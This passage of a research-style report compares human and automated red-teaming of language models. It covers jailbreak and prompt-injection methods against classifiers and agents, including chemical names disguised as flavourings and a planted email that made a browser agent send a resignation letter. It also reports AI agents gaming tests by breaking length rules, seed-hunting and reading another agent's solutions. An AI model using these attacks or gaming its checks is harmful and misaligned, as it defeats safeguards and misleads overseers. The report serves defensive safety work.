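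The system got Llama 3.1 70B to give harmful answers to 75% of requests using only the attacks the researchers gave it at the start, 78% using only the attacks it added, and 82% using both. One sentence in the paper gives the combined result as 86%, but 82% is probably right because it appears in two tables and in the discussion of the main results.

The two separate sets differ by only three percentage points. If this comparison used the same 240 requests as the main experiment, that is about seven requests, which could easily be due to chance. The starting library also had only four entries, while the system added eight, so the system may have had more options.

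More importantly, people had already published many of the attacks it added, including past-tense rewording, lists of examples and the text changes used in Rainbow Teaming. Zhou and colleagues describe the attacks based on logic puzzles and obscure cultural references as novel, but the three totals do not show how much those attacks contributed. The experiment is good evidence that software can find, program and combine published attacks, but much weaker evidence that it can invent new families of attacks.

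In the same paper, a single human-written prompt outperformed four automated methods on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The prompt, by an expert jailbreaker known as Pliny, got 14% of requests answered, while the four methods got at most 5%. AutoRedTeamer, which had that prompt in its starting library, reached 28%. These were models from 2024, and AutoRedTeamer ran mostly on Mixtral 8x22B, which is far weaker than the models available to attackers in 2026.

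OpenAI's automated attackers have produced more surprising examples. One used the trick from the recipe example to try to get a secret PIN. It claimed to be protecting the PIN and asked for a pattern that would detect whether a text revealed it. GPT-Red also learned to find a PIN by repeatedly dividing up the remaining possibilities. Wallace and colleagues do not say that these tricks were new, but the attackers found them without a person writing the attack.

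In principle, a language model can write any text, so no family is strictly out of its reach. It may take an impractical number of attempts to get there, though. Suppose a share $p$ of an attacker's output uses a new idea, and such attacks work with probability $s$. The chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-ps)^n.$$

If the attacker uses an idea in one in a million attempts ($p$) and the idea works 50% of the time ($s$), then 500,000 attempts have only a 22% chance of producing a success for the attacker to learn from. If a person describes the idea and the attacker then uses it in a fifth of its attempts, 50 attempts have a 99.5% chance of at least one success. The person doesn't need to write a working attack. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-Red follows general guidance or a few examples well, so a rough suggestion might be enough.

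The calculation assumes that the attacker has to find the whole idea at once. A learning attacker can do better if partial versions earn some reward, as GPT-Red's progress from blunt commands to elaborate forgeries suggests. People are likely to remain most useful for finding ideas whose partial versions earn no reward, and the need for them should shrink as attackers get better at reasoning about what to try.

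### Goals and entry points that nobody assigned

GPT-Red can't find new points of entry during training, because the training system assigns both the goal and where the text will go. The designers assume that outsiders can't change a user's own instruction file for the agent, so GPT-Red can't change it either.

These rules keep the attacks realistic, but they also prevent GPT-Red from finding any mistakes the designers made about what outsiders can do. If an outsider found a way to edit that instruction file, for instance through a shared project, GPT-Red would not have tested the attacks this made possible.

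People at OpenAI also had to decide that attacks could arrive as images. They built training tasks in which the attacker could alter an advertisement on a web page or a document that the defended model had retrieved. GPT-Red then made a realistic coffee-shop receipt with a malicious web address on it. Staff chose the three goals for the office vending machine. In another test, people drew up ten data-theft tasks, and GPT-Red could choose which to attack next and apply lessons from one to another.

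This limit comes from how OpenAI set up the training, so a different system could get around it. One could give an agent a description of a whole product and ask it to list every place where a stranger's text might enter. Someone would still have to check which of those places outsiders can reach, but software could do much of that checking because it depends on facts about the product.

Zhou and colleagues have automated some of the equivalent work for harms. AutoRedTeamer can start with only the name of a risk, such as hate speech. It breaks the risk into parts, such as coded language, and generates settings where each might occur, from social media to academic writing. The team ran it on all 314 categories of an existing classification of AI risks. Its test cases had an ASR of 90% on Llama 3 8B, compared with 21% for a fixed set that people curated for the same classification. AutoRedTeamer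 could revise its test cases in response to the model, which probably explains much of that gap.

The system found new examples of risks already on the list. It could presumably suggest a 315th category, but someone would still have to decide whether it belonged on the list.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

After a public red-teaming event at the 2024 DEF CON hacker conference, CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, found that automation saves time on tedious testing but can't determine which flaws users should look for. The organisers had no standard definition of a flaw, so they defined it as behaviour that significantly violated the model card, the document in which a developer describes how its model should behave. Participants also had to show that an input was statistically likely to produce the bad output. A team of judges worked all weekend to assess every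 report by hand.

CSET was writing about the testing tools of 2024, which mostly ran tests that people had designed. A current model could probably compare a report with a model card quite well. Developers may still need specialists to judge, for example, whether a set of laboratory instructions would work, but that limit on models' knowledge could disappear.

Choosing the standard for a successful attack is different, because two developers could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it had failed. OpenAI's jailbreak training rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden content and only ask for a change to it, such as a translation, on the reasoning that the answer gives the user nothing materially new. This is defensible, but another developer might worry that a translated manual would reach many more people.

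Of all the human contributions to red-teaming, deciding what to permit has the best claim to need a person in principle, because it concerns who is responsible as well as who is competent. A more capable model could set out the consequences of each choice, and people might come to trust its advice, but the developer still has to answer to users, courts and governments for what it permits.

### Curiosity and unwritten knowledge

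The people who found the early attack families mostly had no assigned goal. Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 of them in December 2022 and January 2023, when formal red teams for language models barely existed. Their jobs ranged from security testing and machine-learning research to art, game design and stock-keeping at a cannabis farm. The researchers identified 12 strategies and 35 techniques from more than 26 hours of recordings. They describe the activity as manual, non-malicious and dependent on teamwork. Curiosity and fun were strong motives, and some participants were also concerned about harm.

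The sample consisted of people active in public discussions and others they recommended, so it provides little evidence about criminals or people who kept their methods private. Participants worked manually partly because good automated attackers did not yet exist. But the interviews help explain why people had such varied ideas. They could choose their own targets, watch what others were doing and pursue something just because it was odd.

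A fixed goal can narrow what people try too. Inie and colleagues suggest this may have happened in HackAPrompt, an earlier contest in which nearly every task was to make the model print the same phrase. A developer who gives contestants a list of targets and a scoring rule may therefore lose some of the variety that makes people useful, and pay more for results similar to those of an automated search.

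Technical expertise seems to matter less than one might expect. In a user study of 92 people that Inie and colleagues review, participants without specialist training could jailbreak models effectively, although those who rated their own knowledge higher tended to do better. Non-specialists may bring knowledge of a particular community, language or job. A hospital worker, for example, knows which shortcuts the staff take and which requests would look routine.

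Models also contain a great deal of cultural knowledge, and AutoRedTeamer's use of obscure references shows that automated attackers can draw on it. People probably keep an advantage where the relevant knowledge is new or unwritten. Developers could reduce that advantage by giving automated attackers recent records of how people use a product, where privacy allows, so the advantage reflects a limit of current systems.

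Novelty rewards like those of Hong and colleagues reproduce part of this curiosity, but the developer has to choose the measure of novelty in advance, whereas a person can notice that an answer is strange without first deciding what kind of strangeness to look for. In *Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger's Compliance, and More*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) probed gpt-oss-20b with a systematic testing tool and then named several distinct ways it failed. Models can already group and label large numbers of transcripts, so there is no clear reason why naming failures should always need a person.

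### Noticing when the judge is wrong

Automated attackers learn from a score, and they are good at finding its faults. When Nasr's team trained an attacker against StruQ, it found that repeating a string many times made the defended model likely to echo it. This earned a high score but revealed almost nothing about the defence. In one of OpenAI's tests, the defended model was told not to output certain symbols, and the attacker asked it to reply in Chinese. The grader counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploit such ambiguous cases.

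In one run in *Claudini*, Claude ran out of real improvements after about 95 versions and began to game the test, for example by using longer strings than the rules allowed and searching for lucky random seeds. In another run, an agent using GPT-5.5 noticed that a Claude agent was working on the same machines, read its solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point.

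Some of these tricks were ingenious. The task was to find an input that made a model produce a random string. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 found that the input had room for the string itself, which no other agent did. The researchers ruled this out because they wanted better search algorithms, but a team that only wanted the model to print the string could have considered it an excellent attack. An automated attacker may be more original than its list of approved attacks suggests, because people discard ideas they regard as cheating.

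People still catch many errors in automatic scoring. Nasr's team checked all its successful attacks by hand to make sure none exploited the scoring. In its contest, the automatic evaluation sometimes failed, and human judges ruled on appeals. When OpenAI replayed human attacks on GPT-5.6, the grader recorded one success, but people who inspected it found that the grader was wrong.

Better tests can do part of this work. Claude's gaming lowered its loss on the training task but did not help on targets it hadn't seen, so the held-out test exposed it automatically. GPT-5.5's shortcut passed that test with the best score of any method, a loss of 0.04 against 0.24 for the best legitimate one. It fell behind the tuned version of an older method only when the researchers tried it on actual prompt injection. A second automated judge could have flagged the shortcut earlier, but only if someone had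 specified in its instructions that the goal was to find better search algorithms.

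## How do developers combine people and automated attackers?

Developers mostly rely on people for new ideas and for judging results, and on software for producing attacks in bulk and repeating tests. Together the work forms a cycle:

1. A person or an automated attacker finds a seed attack that works.
2. Software writes variants with other wording, languages and goals.
3. The developer trains the model or its filters on the variants, along with harmless requests that look similar.
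4. Automated tests check that older attacks still fail and that ordinary requests still get answers.
5. People who had no part in the repair attack the new version.
6. After release, monitoring and reports from outsiders supply the next seeds.

In practice, developers skip some of these steps or reorder them. Anthropic has published an unusually full record of the cycle for Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that guard its Claude models.

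### Anthropic's filters under repeated attack

Anthropic began with a bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. It gave participants ten forbidden questions about weapons of mass destruction and asked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to all of them. According to Anthropic's 2025 announcement of the classifiers, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying over two months, and none succeeded. But the prototype classifiers refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run, so Anthropic built a cheaper version.

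The version that used less compute blocked over 95% of a large set of jailbreaks written by software. In February 2025, Anthropic opened it to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody succeeded on all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

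The most successful methods were familiar types of attack: ciphers, role-play, prompt injection, and replacing the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words. Attackers kept using word substitution in later tests, for example by having the model refer to chemical ingredients as food flavourings. The original output filter checked only the model's answer, which appeared to be about flavourings. Attackers also scattered pieces of a forbidden question through a harmless computer program and had the model reassemble them.

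Cunningham and colleagues responded by replacing the separate input and output filters with a single filter that reads the question and answer together. They built it by giving their standard input filter the answer as well, which required no new training method. With the new filter, red-teamers found serious flaws about half as often. More training data could not have helped the old output filter recognise some of these disguises, because the answer alone didn't contain enough information.

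The new filter needed 50% more compute than the old pair, so the team added a lightweight first stage that passes only suspicious conversations to a larger filter. In the latest version, the first stage is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the defended model's internal activations and passes on about 5.5% of traffic. Training the probe on more than about a quarter of the available data did not improve it. To compare designs, the team used about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers whose attacks had never appeared in the training data, so a filter couldn't score well just by recognising a particular person's habits.

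The table compares the four versions that people attacked. An attack counts as a serious flaw if it got answers to more than five of eight questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Version | Attack queries | Serious flaws | Flaws per million queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Running cost (original = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
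| One filter that reads both sides | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The fall in cost is clear, but the fall in flaws rests on small numbers. If flaws turn up independently at a rate $\lambda$ per query, then $Q$ queries should reveal $m=\lambda Q$ of them on average, and the chance of finding at most one is

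$$P(\text{at most one})=e^{-m}(1+m).$$

At the original system's rate, 198,000 queries would reveal 3.7 flaws on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none, so the latest version's result could be luck. The three newer versions together had 8 flaws in 993,000 queries, less than half the original rate, which is better evidence that the redesign helped. But Anthropic also changed the models behind the filters, half of the questions and the size of the reward between rounds, and these changes may have affected the rate.

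Whether a bounty turns up a universal jailbreak also depends on who takes part. No participant found one for the two-stage version, but expert red-teamers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Participants probably used software too, since the latest version received its 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours, or almost two a minute.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that human red-teaming must continue alongside automated tests, because a team that relies only on synthetic benchmarks can overfit to them. They also found that bugs in the surrounding software could act as jailbreaks, which adversarial training would not fix. Anthropic now runs a standing bounty program for universal jailbreaks and also uses the program to test whether its monitoring detects attacks in progress.

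### A bypass found three days after release

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, with filters meant to stop people from using it for cyberattacks. SC Media reported the results of earlier testing. A public bounty with about 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours of work produced no universal jailbreak and two narrow ones. A private bounty with 2,000 submissions produced none. The testing company 10a Labs spent 20 hours trying and failing to get the older Opus 4.8, running with Fable's safeguards, to create ransomware.

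By 12 June, the US government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. It barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new filter that blocks the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, after 19 days.

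Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, examined the bypass and found it easy to carry out, according to Kahn's June 2026 report in *Fortune*. The 1,000 hours of bounty work had not prevented it, but Anthropic's main concern before release was a method that would unlock many dangerous abilities. The Amazon technique unlocked routine defensive work that Fable's filters blocked only as a precaution. Anthropic found that much weaker models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The company made this assessment itself, when it had a strong interest in getting the model back on the market.

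The new filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic later had to loosen Fable 5's biology safeguards so that they would block far fewer harmless questions.

The dispute showed that there was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic's draft severity scale runs from 0 to 4 and is based on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software, would have been severe in December 2021, but it would score 0 now because every security scanner detects the flaw. A scale like this helps developers decide which reports to act on first, although they must judge what other tools can do.

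Outsiders can also run the regression tests. 0DIN, an AI security testing company, reran its collection of known jailbreaks on successive Claude models. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The suspension interrupted the Fable 5 test, so 11 is a minimum. The decline suggests that Anthropic had blocked most of the known jailbreaks, though attackers could still use some of them without finding new ones.

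### Where OpenAI uses people

OpenAI gives automated attackers a larger part in discovery. Its ChatGPT Atlas browser includes an agent that can read web pages, click and type on the user's behalf. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to take control of this agent. Like GPT-Red, the attacker tests and revises its drafts before making a final attack. In one attack, an email in the user's inbox contained instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the resignation letter.

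OpenAI says the attacker also used strategies that hadn't appeared in its human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports. This goes further than Nasr's team saw in its own automated search two months earlier. But OpenAI doesn't describe these strategies or the size of the human campaign, so the strategies could be new families of attack or just new ways of carrying out familiar ones. The resignation email is an ordinary indirect injection with an unusually elaborate result.

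OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on these attacks and sent it to all Atlas users. It also used records of the attacks to improve monitoring and the agent's safety instructions. When the company sees outsiders using a new technique, it can imitate the technique and train against it in the same way.

OpenAI gives people a supporting role in training, according to its pages on Atlas and GPT-Red. In its GPT-Red announcement, it describes human red-teaming exercises as slow to design and run, and says the examples they produce are valuable but too few and too similar to train a robust model on. The company still plans to use its own and third-party human red-teamers alongside GPT-Red, as well as monitoring after release. Outside testers can also contribute attacks, as Ye and Cui did when they entered their fake-reasoning attack in OpenAI's public contest for gpt-oss-20b. Attacks written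 by people, such as the contest injections that OpenAI replayed against GPT-5.6, also help test whether resistance to GPT-Red's attacks extends to other attacks.

### Choosing what the software should attack

At Google DeepMind, people chose the situations in which software attacked Gemini. The trained model was much more vulnerable when using the calendar tool, which the training had left out, than when using the email tool. The two scenarios differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that the choice of tools to include in training can matter a great deal.

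Microsoft has tried to make some of this work part of ordinary software engineering. PyRIT, its free red-teaming toolkit, automates attacks on a finished system and is mainly for security researchers. Campus Technology's *Microsoft Releases Open Source AI Safety Tools for Agent Development* (2026) describes a newer tool, RAMPART, which builds on PyRIT and is meant for engineers who develop agents. Once a researcher finds a flaw, engineers can use RAMPART to keep testing for it as the product changes.

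Microsoft is paying outsiders for expertise it lacks. In July 2026 it announced the External Red Team Alliance, which supports 18 university labs on six continents and is building a network of specialists who will join its red-teaming. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (2026) argues that no internal team can fully cover every language, region and technical field. This fits the earlier evidence that people are most useful where the relevant knowledge is local or unwritten.

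Microsoft gives the money without conditions, so it can't direct it at particular products. The lab at NYU (2026) received only $25,000, less than the $35,000 Anthropic has offered for one universal jailbreak. Microsoft has announced the alliance's members and aims, but it is too early to say whether the members will find attacks that Microsoft's own team and PyRIT miss.

Government institutes provide another outside check. The UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and the non-profit FAR.AI have red-teamed versions of Anthropic's classifiers. CAISI's tests of the repaired Fable 5 had more direct consequences because the government was then deciding whether to lift its restrictions. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Microsoft says in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) that it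 will work with American officials on shared datasets and procedures for adversarial tests, which would make it easier to compare different developers' results.

Someone also has to write the scoring rules. Scale AI, which red-teams models for several developers, asks its graders to rate a request before they see the answer, because a harmless answer can make the request look innocent. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) explain in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* that graders then judge how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm. For example, a working scanner is a moderate problem if the user wanted to check their own code, but a critical one if they had named a target.

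Scale AI's staff wrote 1,849 prompts covering 20 tactics, and a language model judged the answers. The most permissive of the six models tested, whose weights are free to download, gave harmful help on 44% of the prompts, while the two best closed models did so on less than 1%. The testers also write four versions of a prompt on the same topic, from harmless to dangerous, to check that a model becomes more cautious only as the risk rises, so a model that refused all four would fail.

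### Automated researchers and failures that already have a test

AI agents can also design fixes for a model's bad behaviour. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including giving in to jailbreaks and following prompt injections. Five agents worked on each problem. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, saw the score and tried again. For all ten problems, the best-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen.

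The researchers compared the agents with 28 people who had worked in AI safety for at least a year and published on one of the problems. Each person had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven problems that people tackled, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the people earned $150 an hour.

The comparison was uneven, though. The agents could see their scores and improve their methods, while each person submitted an idea and never learned how it did. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it may partly reflect luck. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception, compared with 20% for people, but the human figure is an average over six researchers' ideas. Claude's best method did only about 20% better than the best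 human one. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, and suggest that people build the tests, agents search for methods, and people then refine the best ones.

The scoring method shows why this success doesn't extend to undiscovered attacks. For each benchmark $b$, the study measures the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves, $c_b$, and combines the results from $B$ benchmarks as a geometric mean:

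$$c_b=\frac{s_b-s_b^0}{1-s_b^0},\qquad G=\Big(\prod_{b=1}^{B}c_b\Big)^{1/B}$$

Here $s_b^0$ is the model's score before training and $s_b$ is its score afterwards. The jailbreak problem used three benchmarks, in which requests came with a nonsense string, a persona or a rewording. A method that achieved 80% of the possible improvement on two of them and 10% on the third would score 40% overall, compared with 57% under an ordinary average. If it achieved nothing on one, its overall score would be zero, so the agents had to deal with all three kinds of attack.

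An attack family that nobody has discovered has no benchmark, so it is not a factor in this product. A method could leave a model completely exposed to it without scoring any lower. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents have nothing to optimise in such cases. Someone first has to notice the failure, then build a test that distinguishes it from harmless behaviour. Once that test exists, agents can work on the problem cheaply for days.

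Repairs can still protect against some unfamiliar attacks. The hidden jailbreak test used a family of attacks absent from the three benchmarks, and the agents' best-scoring method also improved results on it. When the researchers gave agents only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over. Larger training sets also brought no improvement. Both results fit the earlier evidence that the variety of attacks matters more than their number.

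The agents' own ideas were less varied. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, 98% of their methods used the same published technique. Giving them a researcher's idea as a starting point didn't improve their results. The fixes may also have had side effects, which the study's checks were too coarse to rule out. After the fixes for jailbreaks and prompt injection, scores on a test of following ordinary instructions fell by about ten points, which was within the margin of error for a test of that size.

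In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model. After 60 hours, it had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score with about 2,400 examples, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. However, Sonnet 5 had spent those 60 hours improving its score on the automated audit used for this comparison, so the released model may be further ahead in practice.

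### Pay, secrecy and disturbing material

Human testers often work for prizes. Anthropic paid $55,000 to the four successful entrants in its 2025 public challenge, and the other participants won nothing. That works out to about $15 for each hour participants spent, counting those who won nothing. Prizes are a cheap way to buy thousands of hours of effort, but they depend on people who enjoy the work or can afford to go unpaid.

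The supply of human red-teamers may be shrinking. In Kahn (2026), *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work. When the company opened its Arena, a public site for attacking AI models, in 2024, contestants only had to fool a chatbot, and the best of them was a lawyer from Melbourne. Setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill. Gray Swan relaunched the Arena in October 2026. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored its largest contest so far, which offered $300,000 for indirect prompt injections.

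Around 15,000 people have joined the Arena's online community, and the number has held up only because Gray Swan has worked to keep them interested. The new site has beginner exercises and training certificates, and successful contestants can move on to paid testing. If these efforts fail, developers will lose some of the variety of backgrounds that made early red-teamers useful, even if the remaining specialists are more skilled.

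Gray Swan also runs closed contests for developers, sometimes on models without their usual safeguards, and participants must sign nondisclosure agreements. Secrecy keeps attacks that work away from criminals, and Anthropic's severity scale gives a jailbreak a lower score if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. But secrecy also prevents other developers from training on the attack and makes a company's claims harder to check.

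Publishing too freely also carries risks. Researchers at the security company Dreadnode released a Meta model's complete answers to some of their attacks, including malicious code and steps for making dangerous chemicals, without first coordinating with Meta. One of the researchers told Help Net Security that the purpose was to raise awareness (*AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, 2026).

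Testers may also have to read the material they are trying to prevent, such as encouragement of self-harm or descriptions of abuse. Software could spare them some of this, but Dreadnode found that well-protected models often refuse to write attacks on such subjects, even for a legitimate test. The company used Kimi 2.5, a less restrictive Chinese model, as both attacker and judge. So the subjects most likely to distress people are among the harder ones to automate, and a person still has to check a sample of the judge's decisions.

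### Too many reports, and slow repairs

Dreadnode's system let one person run 674 attacks on Llama Scout, a mid-sized open model from 2025, in about three hours, and 85% of them worked. At that speed, the slow part is reviewing the results. Someone has to decide which of several hundred findings are real, which are mistakes by the judge, and which would matter in an actual product. Many will also differ only in wording, as some of the attacks in the Gray Swan contest did.

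Bounty programmes for ordinary software face the same problem. Microsoft paid more than $20 million for 2,531 eligible reports in the year to June 2026, an average of about $8,000 each, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges*. Reports rose sharply in the second half of the year as researchers used AI to find flaws. Those payments cover all of Microsoft's products, but a jailbreak bounty could attract a similar increase in submissions, and each one takes staff time even if it earns no payment.

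Automatic grading helps, but it makes mistakes. During Anthropic's public challenge, the grader refused to assess about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on one question, apparently because the answers were too harmful. Anthropic estimates that rerunning the grader would have changed 0.26% of all results, and it regraded the work of two people who had narrowly missed finishing.

How quickly a developer can repair a flaw depends on the type of repair. Peng and colleagues' experiment suggests that software can turn one example of a new jailbreak into training data for a filter within hours, and Anthropic needed less than three weeks to train, test and release its new filter for Fable 5. Changing a filter's design takes longer. Contestants were getting past Anthropic's output filter by substituting words in February 2025, and the paper on the filter's replacement appeared in January 2026.

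Training the model itself to resist a new attack can also be slow. OpenAI's contest had collected the fake-reasoning attack by late August 2025, but GPT-5.1, released that November, was still highly vulnerable to it, and OpenAI reported strong resistance only with GPT-5.6 in July 2026. Even after a developer has a fix, other companies may need to install it. When OpenAI published its account of GPT-Red's attack on the office vending machine, it had already reported the flaws, but the new safeguards were still being tested.

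## How can a team tell that more attack data has stopped helping?

Collecting attacks, checking them and fixing the flaws they expose all take money and staff time, so a developer needs to know when new batches of attacks have stopped making the model safer and whether a different kind of search would work better. Several measurements help, but each can look reassuring while the model is still easy to break.

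### Robustness plotted against the amount of data

In the basic experiment, the team trains copies of a model on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 attacks from one source, with the same proportion of harmless requests each time. It then tests every copy on new attacks from that source and on attack families that none of the copies saw in training. Suppose the attack success rate per attempt is 12%, 6%, 3% and 3% on attacks from the same source, and 40%, 37%, 36% and 36% on the unseen families. Then the first 4,000 training attacks helped, mostly against attacks from the same source, and the next 4,000 made no visible difference.

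However, a team needs about 3,800 test attacks for each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a further fall from 3% to 2%. Single readings can also mislead. In one of Tava's runs, the attacker's variety recovered from 0.66 to 0.83 of its original level within two updates, then fell again. Tava required three low readings in a row to date the onset of narrowing, and a team looking for a plateau could use a similar rule.

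A team can more easily check the training logs for the share of answer groups that still produce a gradient, but this share doesn't measure whether the attacks are new. In Tava's runs, the attacker's share rose from 39% to 89% while its attacks became more alike.

A team should be most suspicious of a curve that flattens near zero, as the results for Meta SecAlign showed. Nasr and colleagues found the same gap in two defences that change only the prompt. Ready-made attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. A team should also run an adaptive attack, with the same budget, against every copy of its model and plot those results too.

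### Leaving out one family at a time

The unseen families in the basic experiment might happen to be unusually easy or hard. A fairer method is to leave out each known family in turn, train on the rest and test on the one left out. For family $i$, let $c_i$ be the ASR before training, $a_i$ the ASR after training on all families and $b_i$ the ASR after training on all the others. The share of the protection that carries over is then

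$$T_i=\frac{c_i-b_i}{c_i-a_i}.$$

If the three rates are 60%, 5% and 38%, $T_i$ is 22/55, or 40%. Training on the other families gives 40% of the protection that including this family would give.

If $a_i$ falls and $b_i$ stays the same when the team repeats this with twice as much data, the extra attacks are improving resistance only to families already in the collection. With 20 families, each repetition takes 21 training runs, which is practical for a small filter but expensive for a large model.

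Testing on an attack family left out of training can give too optimistic a result if a similar family stays in the training data. In *Antares-Smaug*, protection carried over well to similar attacks and poorly to different ones, so a team should leave out whole groups of related families. It could also train only on families known before a certain date and test on those found later. Even then, the test includes only families already discovered, and undiscovered ones may have less in common with the training data.

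### The chance that the next attack is new

A team can estimate how much its current search is still missing from the families that the search has found only once. The method dates from the Second World War, when the codebreakers Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it, as IMAGINARY's *The Enigma behind the Good–Turing formula* recounts. If $n$ working attacks include $f_1$ families that appear exactly once, the chance that the next working attack belongs to an unseen family is about

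$$\hat U=\frac{f_1}{n}.$$

To see why, suppose we remove one of the $n$ attacks at random. Its family is missing from the remaining attacks only if that family appeared exactly once, which has probability $f_1/n$. The next attack is compared with $n$ attacks instead of $n-1$, so the chance that it comes from a new family is about $f_1/n$ too.

Suppose 1,000 automated attacks include 20 families that appear only once each. The chance that the next attack is from a new family is then 2%, so the team can expect to check about 50 more attacks to find one. If 1,000 attacks from a public contest include 150 families that appear only once each, the chance is 15%, or about one in seven. With sampling error alone, these chances range from roughly 1% to 3% and from 12% to 18%, so the two sources clearly differ.

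*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies this estimate to software fuzzing by treating program behaviours like species in a rainforest. In one example, a fuzzer tested an image-processing library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 execution paths had occurred exactly once, so the chance that the next input would reveal a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had occurred exactly once, and the chance had fallen to about 0.8 in a million.

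The time since the last discovery would have wrongly suggested that the search was becoming more productive. It was 18 minutes at the first check and 31 seconds at the second, although by the second check the search was finding new paths about a tenth as fast. A red team could make the same mistake if it keeps going because someone found something new this morning.

A team can also estimate the total number of families its search could ever find, using the number seen once, $f_1$, and the number seen twice, $f_2$. For large samples, the total is roughly the number found so far plus $f_1^2/(2f_2)$. A team with 60 families, 20 of them seen once and 10 seen twice, would estimate a total of 80. This estimate is less dependable. In Böhme's example, it was about 6,370 paths after 12 hours and 5,408 after a week.

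Both estimates cover only attacks that the process that produced the sample can generate, as Böhme says of the fuzzer. The earlier generator never produces ten of the 20 attack families, yet after 1,000 attacks $f_1$ would be zero, and so would the estimated chance of a new family. To detect the missing families, the team needs attacks from a second source, such as a contest, and can count how many belong to families that the generator has never produced.

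The search process also has to stay the same for such estimates to be reliable. Böhme's estimates worked reasonably well even though the fuzzer used feedback, but they missed sudden advances. Ten minutes into the run, the fuzzer had reached 70.5% of the program's statements. A related forecast predicted that it would reach 71.7% after five more minutes, but it reached 83.3%. An attacker that learns could make a similar jump just after its discovery rate seemed to have fallen to zero.

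The estimate depends heavily on how a team groups attacks into families. Zymet and colleagues sorted 1,414 successful tactics into nine families. If each tactic counted as its own family, many might appear only once and the estimate could be high. With nine broad families, the estimate for the same attacks would probably be close to zero. A team should define the families before counting and have two people label a sample independently. It could also report the estimate at two levels of detail.

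Automatic labels need care for the same reason. Tava's program labelled any successful attack that fitted none of its seven families "Other", so two unrelated discoveries would look the same until someone read them. Copied attacks can lower the estimate even if the contestants are as inventive as before. If contestants reuse a popular template 500 times, $n$ rises while $f_1$ hardly changes. Removing near-copies first, or counting people instead of attacks, reduces this effect.

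### Failures too rare to appear in a test

When no attack in a test works, its ASR is zero, but some attacks may have come closer than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this information to predict failures in much larger samples. They measured each request's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it contains the harmful behaviour. If $Q(n)$ is the probability that only one request in $n$ exceeds, they found that for large $n$ it roughly follows

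$$-\ln Q(n)\approx C\,n^{-\gamma},$$

where $C$ and $\gamma$ are constants fitted to the ten highest-risk requests in the test.

Suppose one request in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of drawing a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-10,000 chance. The left side falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, as $n$ grows from 100 to 1,000. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase, the riskiest of 10,000 requests should draw a harmful answer about once in 460 tries, and the riskiest of 100,000 about once in 60. A team could forecast this from 1,000 requests without seeing a single harmful answer.

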